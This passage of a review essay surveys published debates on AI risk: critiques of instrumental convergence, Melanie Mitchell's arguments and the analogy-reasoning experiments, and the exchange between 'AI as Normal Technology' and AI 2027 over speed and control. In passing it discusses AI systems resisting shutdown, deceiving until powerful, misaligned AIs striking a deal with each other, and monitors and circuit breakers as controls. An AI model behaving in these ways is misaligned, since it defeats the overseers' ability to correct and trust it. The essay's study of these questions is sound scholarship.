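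The exchange has also included few direct replies. Tarsney's response to Gallow and Thorstad rates as "answered" on the uptake scale because he describes their criticisms correctly and responds with new proofs. He also adopts a narrower thesis than Bostrom's and thanks Thorstad for comments on an earlier draft. Thorstad's 2026 version defends almost the same criticism without mentioning Tarsney's paper, the best published reply to it, though it cites a different paper by Tarsney on deception. No reply by Gallow to Tarsney, or by Turner to either critic, has turned up. Turner narrowed his claims, but nothing links this to Gallow or Thorstad, so it does not count as "claim changed".

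Gallow's criticism has had some effect on authors who take the risk seriously. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite him when they say that the exact force of convergence arguments "remains under investigation". They sympathize with the point that AI systems may want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying every rival.

Other philosophers have challenged different parts of the thesis. Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support dangerous convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rational agents must preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue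 one of its goals. Gallow, by contrast, considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and his approach suggests a reply. When an agent that wants paperclips decides whether to change its goal, it still has the old one and can foresee that the change will lead to fewer paperclips.

Many of these critics have ties to the safety community. Gallow wrote his paper during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, and posted the draft on a safety forum for feedback. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* came out of a project involving the Global Priorities Institute, which also published Thorstad's 2024 version. Thorstad co-edited the book that contains Carlsmith's later statement of the argument from power-seeking. Thorstad also cites Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who disagrees with him about the singularity,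 for the view that AI agents built on language models are less likely to misread their instructions.

These connections probably help critics and defenders state each other's arguments correctly, and they show that safety organisations will support work that weakens a central argument for their concerns. They also mean that both sides tend to use the same tools. Most of these papers are about what an agent that maximises expected utility would do, and Thorstad sets aside whether AI systems are such agents.

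Gallow ends by asking for more empirical work on what future AI systems will want, if they want anything. Thorstad's argument about luck suggests one experiment. Researchers could train many versions of a system on slightly different data and rewards, then test how often they resist shutdown in situations not seen in training. If nearly all of them accepted shutdown, Turner's rearrangements would be a poor guide to the goals that training produces. Researchers could not just ask the systems whether they would accept shutdown, because the test would have to catch those that only pretend to.

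## Melanie Mitchell on AI understanding and the replies she drew

Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney disagree about what an ideally consistent agent would do, but Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a highly intelligent machine would be one. She has long studied how people and machines form concepts and make analogies, and her doubts about catastrophe come from her view of what intelligence is. She has also run experiments on existing AI systems, so readers can compare the replies to her claims about future machines with the replies to her claims about current ones, which anyone can test.

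### Four fallacies about progress in AI

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell asks why AI researchers so often expect success too soon, and she blames four mistaken assumptions. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and several carmakers promised self-driving cars by 2020. Periods of enthusiasm and heavy funding, known as AI springs, have repeatedly ended in AI winters. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

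The first fallacy Mitchell describes is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Admirers called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 first steps towards general AI. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She thinks the obstacle has always been common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that nobody knows how to give a machine.

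The second is to assume that tasks people find easy are easy for machines too. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell asks who finds it challenging, and points out that charades is much harder for a computer because players have to act, use language and guess what others are thinking. People overlook the difficulty of seeing and moving because evolution has made them good at both.

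For the third fallacy, Mitchell borrows the term "wishful mnemonics", which Drew McDermott coined in 1976. A programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and then trying to persuade people that it understands something. Mitchell applies the point to tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. A program can outscore people on that test by exploiting statistical cues in the questions, which would not show that it understands language in general.

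The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. According to Mitchell, almost all AI research treats the mind as information processing that could run without a body. She counters with work on embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on perception, action and emotion, and that even abstract concepts grow out of bodily experience. One of her targets is a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote before he set out the six premises about power-seeking. She comments "No body needed!" on its estimate of how much computing power would match the human brain, given the right software.

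The first three fallacies are reasons to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from an impressive new result. They don't imply a date for human-level AI, and Mitchell gives none. She expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue. No winter had arrived by October 2026, but she hadn't said when the next one would come, so this hardly counts against her. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter wished that skeptics like Mitchell would publish numbers, because it was impossible to tell whether her timelines were longer than anyone else's.

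### The paperclip machine and common sense

Mitchell uses the fourth fallacy against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. His usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, imagines a superintelligent climate controller that must return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell had debated Russell at the Munk Debates two months before she posted the paper.

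Mitchell objects that both examples seem to assume a machine that has superhuman intelligence but no common sense, while keeping the speed and programmability of a computer. In people, intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and a commonsense grasp of the world. She finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that "pure rationality" could exist without these, and says it is "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated".

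Mitchell's argument supports the claim that a superintelligence would have common sense, but it dispels the worry only if common sense would also stop the machine from pursuing a terrible goal. A machine could know what people want without caring about it. A climate controller with common sense would know that the people who asked for less carbon dioxide did not want to die, but if its only goal concerned carbon dioxide, that knowledge would give it no reason to spare them. Bostrom's paperclip machine would also have to understand people very well to outwit them.

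Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, made a similar objection in a forum comment on Mitchell's paper. He found it plausible that advanced AI would have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense. But he said none of these directly solves the problem of misaligned goals, because sociopaths have all of them and we would not want sociopaths to have superhuman intelligence. If sociopaths lack empathy, that would support his point, since it would show that a mind can be intelligent without the emotion that restrains most people from cruelty.

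Some of the traits on Mitchell's list could even add to the danger. In Turner's model, a machine resists shutdown because staying on would serve its goal. A machine with a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy might also resist because it wanted to survive.

Ngo conceded that early descriptions of AI as purely rational were misguided. He thought the early arguments for AI risk could be restated with less reliance on that picture, and said he had tried to do so in his own report. He also agreed with Mitchell about wishful mnemonics, and partly about the second fallacy, though he noted that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. He disagreed about embodiment, arguing that programs that learn by trial and error already have perceptions and actions. His comment rates as "answered" on the uptake scale rather than "claim changed", because he did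 not say that Mitchell had prompted his report.

A longer reply, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. The reviewer calls the fourth fallacy the weakest part of the paper and accuses Mitchell of committing the third herself. The reviewer argues that she takes a fact about human intelligence, that it is intertwined with emotion and bias, and assumes the word "intelligence" must imply the same features when applied to machines.

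In the comments, the reviewer gives the example of a chess program with plenty of computing power whose goal is to protect its pawns at all costs instead of its king. It would pursue a silly goal with great skill, which clearly illustrates the orthogonality thesis. But Mitchell could fairly answer that a chess program is narrow. It can easily combine great skill with a silly goal because it has no wider understanding, and the dispute is about whether a machine with that understanding could do the same.

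The review is less convincing on embodiment, which it treats as a question of computing power. The reviewer says that if the body does some of our thinking, a machine might need 2, 10 or 100 times more computing power than the brain alone, and engineers will eventually supply it. A commenter objected that nearly all the computation happens in the brain, and suggested a better reason why bodies matter. A baby with blocks can push one, see what happens, then do something different and compare the results, which teaches cause and effect more cleanly than thousands of hours of video would. This argument is closer to the research Mitchell cites, and faster processors wouldn't provide that experience. But a robot or an accurate simulation could, so the argument is a reason to expect delay rather than failure.

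The reviewer also says Mitchell understood the orthogonality thesis poorly, yet concedes in the comments that she summarised Bostrom and Russell well. The concession is fairer, since Mitchell quotes the thesis correctly and then attacks an assumption it doesn't make, that the machine lacks common sense. The reviewer, to their credit, partly blames safety researchers for having so little accessible literature. The comments also include the point that a textbook would have answered this common objection.

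The reviewer also suggests a better argument than Mitchell's. A machine that wants only paperclips may be very hard to build, because people produce the training data and some of their other values would come with it. Developers now train their most capable systems on human writing, which may explain the good moral reasons that Thorstad got from GPT-4o. The argument makes a single absurd goal seem less likely, but human writing also contains greed and cruelty, and a system can learn to describe values without acting on them.

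Mitchell did not reply in either discussion. Her paper addresses a related question in a footnote, where she says that machines will need the same basic knowledge as people if they are to work with us. That explains why humanlike AI would be useful, but not why dangerous AI would have to be humanlike. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she presented the fallacies, contains a better defence. It argues against hastily dismissing certain human features as quirks of our design, because any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. If so, the reviewer's charge of anthropomorphism fails, but someone would still have to show which features intelligence requires and that they include concern for other people.

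### What it would mean for a language model to understand

Mitchell took a more open position on machine minds in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), written with David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist and president of the Santa Fe Institute. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2023, reviews the arguments over whether systems such as GPT-3 understand the text they produce. It cites a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

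People who deny that language models understand say that training on text teaches a model the form of language without its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly, for example, without ever having felt a tickle. The other side points out that by then the models often matched or beat people on standard tests of comprehension.

Mitchell and Krakauer show how such tests can mislead. In one, the solver reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. The language model BERT scored almost as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right answer. When they changed the data to remove these cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

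The two authors believe that human understanding rests on concepts, by which they mean internal models of things, situations and causes. Concepts let people learn from little data, predict what would happen if something were different, and explain themselves to others. Astronomy advanced this way when Kepler replaced Ptolemy's many epicycles with ellipses and Newton then explained the planets' motion by gravity.

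Mitchell and Krakauer end with three open questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in a language model? Do the models form something like human concepts, even without physical experience? If they don't, could their enormous stores of correlations let them do what humans do with concepts, or things humans can't do at all? Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may already have produced new modes of understanding, and mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. Krakauer answered "Yes and no" when asked whether GPT-4 really understands us in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 really understand what we're saying?* (2023).

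This openness weakens the argument Mitchell made in 2021. If a machine can understand proteins or language in a way no person does, human psychology is a poor guide to which mental attributes must occur together. A mind built differently might not need human emotions. AlphaFold has great ability without a body, feelings or a sense of self, though it has no worrying goals and so is not an example of a dangerous superintelligence. Mitchell could still maintain that general intelligence is different, but she would need an argument about general intelligence itself, because evidence about people covers only one kind.

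### The experiments on analogy

Mitchell's claims about present systems led to a different sort of exchange. In 2022, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) posted *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* the following year. They reported that GPT-3 could solve new analogy problems with no training on the task. They tested it on word analogies, letter strings, grids of digits and short stories.

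Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter had earlier used letter strings to build computer models of analogy-making. In one such problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must say how i j k l should change. Most people answer i j k m. Webb and his co-authors used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled sequence. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 UCLA students on most types of problem.

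GPT-3 might have solved the puzzles because they resembled sequences in its training text, where the alphabet nearly always appears in its usual order. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) with shuffled alphabets and larger gaps between letters, and GPT-3 did badly. They concluded that the original methods could not establish a general ability to reason.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a more systematic version. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and two more from non-letter symbols. If e and m trade places, for example, the alphabet begins a b c d m f. Then a b c d changes to a b c m, and i j k l should change to i j k e. Someone who understands what "next" means can solve this as easily as the original. Lewis and Mitchell gave such problems to 136 people recruited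 online and to three OpenAI models.

Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger and did worst with symbols. The models' mistakes were also less sensible. About 39% of a sample of human errors followed another rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Lewis and Mitchell had first checked that the models could follow the order of the new alphabets, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time.

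### Webb's reply and Mitchell's answer

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered both sets of critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They accepted that GPT-4 fails on shuffled alphabets but disagreed about the cause. They argued that the problems require finding each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting. GPT-4 may therefore be able to reason but fail these problems because it cannot count.

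To test this, they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run short programs. Without being told to, it often wrote one to look up the positions of the letters. It could then treat the puzzle as one about numbers, in which 5 6 7 8 changes to 5 6 7 9. With this help GPT-4 did about as well as the people they tested. The preprint lists 50 GPT-4 errors on 120 problems, or about 58% correct, so human-level performance on this task still includes many mistakes. A sample of that size could also miss a modest difference between GPT-4 and people.

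Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) published a revised version under the same title in *PNAS Nexus*, with more evidence for their explanation. GPT-4 without programs scored 21.7%, and the version that could run programs scored 22.5% when told not to, so the programs do seem to have made the difference. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped a little, but it still did worse than people. It was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters of the shuffled alphabet were.

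Lewis and Mitchell (2024) replied to the preprint in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They described Webb's experiment fairly and at length, then denied that the puzzles require counting. A solver needs to know only which letter comes after b in a shuffled alphabet, not that b is the sixth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string problems, so a solution that converts letters into numbers avoids using the ability the problems were designed to test.

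Lewis and Mitchell have the better argument about their own problems. Their simple problems require moving only one place along the alphabet, and GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter. Trouble with counting is a better explanation for the failures on Hodel and West's problems, some of which require a jump of two places. Webb's group used both kinds of problem. On one type with a jump of two, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed a jump of one and never ran a program to check.

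Webb and colleagues had a good answer to the complaint that GPT-4 had only turned a strange puzzle into a familiar one. People also use familiar problems to understand unfamiliar ones, which is the basic use of analogy, and GPT-4 worked out the conversion by itself. This shows that the whole system can handle problems unlike those in its training data if it can find a familiar equivalent. It is weaker evidence about problems with no convenient equivalent. In the preprint, GPT-4 with programs failed all 20 problems that involved correcting a faulty sequence and 14 of the 20 that involved sorting, though about two-thirds of those errors followed some other valid rule.

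Lewis and Mitchell extended their tests to the digit grids and the stories. In a digit grid, the solver works out a pattern across rows and columns to fill in a blank, which was always in the bottom right corner in the original problems. They moved the blank in some problems and replaced the digits with symbols in others. Each story problem asked which of two stories was more like a third. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. The right match was a girl who suspects that some records are bad and wants to check, but can't afford them. The wrong match was a girl who wants the records, can't afford them and then decides that they are probably boring.

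| Problem | Humans | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit grids, original | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, blank moved | 77% | 48% |
| Digit grids, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, original | 78% | 86% |
| Stories, right answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

The fall from 81% to 48% is the most telling result, because moving the blank doesn't require any extra counting. GPT-4 could also locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. Webb's group could suggest some other obstacle, such as a model's tendency to continue text from the end. But if each failure is explained by a different obstacle, it becomes hard to say what would count as evidence that a model can't reason by analogy.

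The other results are more favourable to GPT-4. It beat people on the original grids, its accuracy barely fell when symbols replaced digits, and it did slightly better than people even on the reworded stories. It got all 18 stories right when the correct answer came first and 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way. Lewis and Mitchell admit that 18 stories are too few to measure the effect of rewording. They also report that people and models did poorly on the hardest letter strings whether or not the alphabet was shuffled.

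Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Webb's group wants to isolate the ability to reason by analogy from everything else a task demands, as a psychologist would with a child. Lewis and Mitchell say an ability that disappears after a trivial change is not general. Their standard is more useful to someone who has to rely on a model's answers. If the concern is what AI might be able to do, GPT-4 using programs is more relevant, since a company or a criminal would use whatever tools were available.

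### Concessions on each side

Webb and colleagues conceded that running a program to count letters is not a humanlike solution. In the 2025 version they added that models may still rely on something close to retrieval in other kinds of reasoning, such as logic. In 2024 they wrote that GPT-4's failure "stems from" a difficulty with counting, but in 2025 they called this only the most likely cause.

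Lewis and Mitchell became more cautious as well. In their first paper, they wrote that the models "lack the robustness and generality" of human analogy-making. In their second, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they wrote that the models often lack this robustness and may have some capacity for abstract reasoning. Neither group says the other's criticism led it to soften its wording, so both rate as "answered" rather than "claim changed".

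Lewis and Mitchell wrote a critique, Webb replied, and they answered the reply. This counts as reciprocal engagement, which the exchanges over Chalmers, Walsh and Thorstad did not reach in published papers. The 2025 version of Webb's reply does not discuss the result with moved blanks, although Lewis and Mitchell had posted it about a month before the journal received the manuscript.

Outside researchers consider the matter unsettled. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) says the evidence is conflicting on whether models can carry analogies into new domains. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarises Lewis and Mitchell's findings that people did much better than the models and that even small changes to the alphabet hurt the models' performance.

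### Why the experimental claims drew fuller replies

Mitchell's testable claims led to new experiments, journal papers and an answer to the reply, while her argument about superintelligence drew thoughtful forum posts that she did not answer. Shared standards probably explain part of this difference. Lewis and Mitchell adopted Webb's definition of a correct answer, although letter-string problems have no single correct answer. Webb's group took their shuffled alphabet from Hodel and West. Both sides released their data, and Lewis and Mitchell first noticed in the Webb group's results that GPT-4 was sensitive to the order of the stories.

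No comparable test exists for whether intelligence can be separated from emotion or common sense. Ngo could cite sociopaths and the LessWrong reviewer could cite a chess program, but Mitchell could dispute the relevance of either example, and nobody could settle the question by experimenting on a superintelligence.

However, the cases differ in more than testability. Webb, Holyoak and Lu are cognitive scientists, not safety researchers, and they were defending their own published result, while Ngo and the reviewer were defending ideas made famous by Bostrom and Russell. People usually have more reason to reply when a critic names their paper. A fairer comparison would need a safety researcher whose experiment Mitchell had criticised, or a cognitive scientist with a theory of superintelligent machines' goals.

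A Microsoft research programme also funded both sides of the analogy dispute, and Webb had moved to Microsoft Research by 2025. Both sides disclosed these ties in their papers, as Borgerson's disclosure rule requires. They still reached opposite conclusions about models made by OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor.

### What the ARC-AGI scores refute

The models in these experiments are now old. Lewis and Mitchell left systems trained specifically for reasoning to future work, so their results show how GPT-4 behaved but don't establish a permanent limit on language models. In 2021 Mitchell had described abstracting from particular cases and making analogies as part of the frontier of AI research. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test something close to that ability with puzzles the solver has not seen before. In the first version, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out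 the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on this version.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. The foundation reports that the best AI system scored 0.5% at release, and that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it use OpenAI's own methods for managing what it had seen so far.

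These scores refute the claim that AI systems can solve only problems that closely resemble their training data, at least for puzzles of this kind. They also count against a strong form of the embodiment argument, because Astra, which has no physical body, learned the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. As with GPT-4's programs, how we interpret the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% depends on whether we are testing the model alone or with its tools.

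The scores do not show how Astra solves the puzzles. BERT's near-human score fell after a small change to the test, and GPT-4's high score on digit grids fell when the blank was moved. Researchers could change details of ARC-AGI-3 that should not matter and check whether people and models still succeed, as Lewis and Mitchell did with letter strings. Even if the models passed, Mitchell and Krakauer's third question would remain, because a system might be as reliable as a person without using anything like human concepts.

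A high score also doesn't show what a system's goals are. Mitchell's reply to Bostrom and Russell needs evidence that common sense would make intelligent machines care about people, not just that they would have it, and a puzzle benchmark cannot provide that evidence. If anything, the scores make the question more urgent, because they weaken her other reason for calm, that machines with general intelligence are a long way off.

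## "AI as Normal Technology" and the authors of AI 2027

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton accept that AI's capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but argue that people can stop AI from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. Unlike Mitchell's, their argument does not depend on general intelligence being a long way off. Two weeks earlier, by coincidence, a group of forecasters had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost everything within a few years. Commentators soon paired the two, as the political scientist Henry Farrell describes in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. The two groups criticised each other's views, and by November they had published an article together.

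The essay went through some review, although the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, is not a journal. Narayanan and Kapoor thank one anonymous peer reviewer, and they thank Gillian Hadfield and Seth Lazar for detailed comments during and after an institute workshop on AI and democratic freedoms. They also showed drafts to people who disagree with them, including Ajeya Cotra, who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say in the acknowledgements what the reviewer objected to or what changed as a result.

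Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. They do not answer counterarguments point by point, because that would have made the essay several times longer, and they promise to elaborate in later work. This is reasonable for a first statement of a position, but it leaves most of the answers to critics for the follow-ups.

### Why the effects of AI might be slow

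The essay distinguishes three stages that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the social process by which more people and organisations adopt the products, which may require new habits, laws and ways of organising firms. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example in which a language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Once society has fully adapted, software might be extremely personalised.

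A sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects, because each later stage has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool for predicting sepsis, which the company Epic sold to hospitals, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed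 antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis.

Many people can also adopt a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a gap between capability and reliability. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced more realistic data, which in turn improved the driving. But that loop took more than two decades, because a company can't safely send a car into difficult traffic until the car has driven reliably in easier conditions. The same gap has held back AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel.

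Benchmarks usually measure capability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised law, and a lawyer's most valuable work often has no single correct answer. "AI as Normal Technology" generalises from this example, warning that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble professional work.

### Intelligence, power and control

People have changed little biologically since prehistory, yet they can now alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the important quantity is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that people get it mainly from knowledge and tools. Because AI is one of those tools, they compare AI with people who use it, not with people working unaided. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

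Narayanan and Kapoor describe a two-step route to disaster in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and rely on alignment, the attempt to make powerful systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to prevent the first step, largely with methods from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before and during use, monitors watch for odd behaviour, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, taken from computer security, a program gets only the access its job requires.

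The essay makes two predictions that could count against this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams and use simple software. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. It argues that a system that takes orders too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

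However, this reasoning only works if a system's behaviour in small matters predicts its behaviour in large ones, and a deceptive system would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility and call deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI to detect lies and put further defences around it. These are good reasons to expect developers to catch some deception, but they do not restore the argument about gradual trust, which was supposed to work without anyone solving a hard problem first.

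On policy, the essay recommends resilience, preparing to limit the damage from shocks nobody can foresee. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for developers who want to use AI to find security flaws in their own software. It opposes nonproliferation, restricting powerful AI to a few actors through measures such as licences or bans on open models, which anyone can download and modify.

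Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions could do harm even if they are well meant. If many products depend on a few models, one flaw exposes all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions would also concentrate power and leave safety research to the staff of a few companies. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They admit that open models would help to govern normal technology but might release a superintelligence that nobody controls. For now they would promote openness cautiously and prepare to change course. In a review for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend work they admire, a legal scholar notes that the argument does not apply to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

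### The scenario and the first reply

AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, describes a very different chain of causes, in which AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research and each improved system speeds it up more. In the scenario, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years, while the United States and China enter an arms race. Governments and armed forces adopt the new systems quickly, and superintelligent AI helps remove any remaining obstacles. In the worst branch, each country relies on a misaligned AI for defence against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. In another, a mediocre method of control gives humanity enough time to survive.

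Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, runs the AI Futures Project. Later in 2025 the group published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long response to "AI as Normal Technology". It quotes the essay at length before disputing it, so readers can check whether the criticism is fair.

The most damaging objection is that diffusion may be fast where it matters most, inside AI companies. A hospital may take decades to adopt a new tool, but an AI company can use its latest model the day it is ready, because it faces little regulation and its staff are expert users. If the important feedback loop runs inside these companies, the history of factories and hospitals is a poor guide to its speed. The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement the key disagreement and is surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it. "AI as Normal Technology"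 says only that unbounded speedups in AI methods may be possible, that a gradual increase in automation is more likely, and that how fast methods improve is not directly relevant to AI's effects.

The reply adds that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. It also describes an untested update to Grok, the AI built into the social network X, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. The company briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is a good counterexample to the paperclip robot argument, because the company found and corrected the fault only after releasing the system to the public.

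On control, the AI Futures Project compares ordinary computer security with espionage. Google knows that Gmail's spam filter isn't plotting against it, but an intelligence agency can't assume that its staff are loyal, so it has to consider their loyalty as well as its security measures. A misaligned AI would resemble a disloyal employee, and security measures would help less the more capable it was. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to the human level. The analogy is sound for very capable systems but leaves open whether such systems will exist.

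The AI Futures Project also objects to the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree by a factor of ten about the annual risk of death from nuclear war, yet "AI as Normal Technology" uses nuclear war as its example of a risk that is not speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could erode social trust, which no one has modeled precisely either. In early 2020, some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as unproven because it required assumptions about how the virus would spread. The AI Futures Project is right that uncertainty is a poor reason to act as if a danger were absent. But Narayanan and Kapoor do favor policies that would limit the damage from many kinds of disaster, including misalignment. The two sides disagree about whether a danger that may not exist can justify restrictions that would definitely do some harm.

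The reply is less persuasive on human limits. The AI Futures Project argues against assuming that forecasting stops improving at the human level. A writer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, and the superforecasters Philip Tetlock later identified beat them. But these gains came from people using better methods and tools, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor say human ability grows. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting might be close to its limit, and ends by calling Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps "75% allies".

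### The September 2025 guide

Narayanan and Kapoor responded with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They attribute the reply to Alexander and say that he mostly talks past them, and that they would probably talk past him in a point-by-point response. They preferred moderated conversations and had held eight to ten of them with various opponents over the previous year.

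Still, the guide answers several of the objections. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they should have been much more explicit about self-improvement. They do not expect it to produce superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so improving its technical design will not remove them. A better model cannot by itself shorten a drug trial or reform an air traffic control system that still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

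The AI Futures Project had anticipated part of this answer. In its reply, it said that companies with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Many of the outside obstacles are people who refuse permission or want more evidence, and they can change their minds. Whether the obstacles would hold therefore depends heavily on how persuasive AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends more on their prediction about persuasion than the few paragraphs they give it in the essay suggest.

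In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander ignored their premises about forecasting. They argue that enormous amounts of computation help much less in forecasting than in chess, so a trained team with simple software can get nearly all the available accuracy. They never claimed that evolution had brought the human brain to a final limit, and they expect better data, training and AI tools to improve human forecasters. Their reply makes the claim clearer and easier to test.

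The two sides also disagree about observable facts. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but the figure included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before but far below the 76% in the AI Futures Project's reply. The studies may have asked different doctors different questions, but neither side explains the gap.

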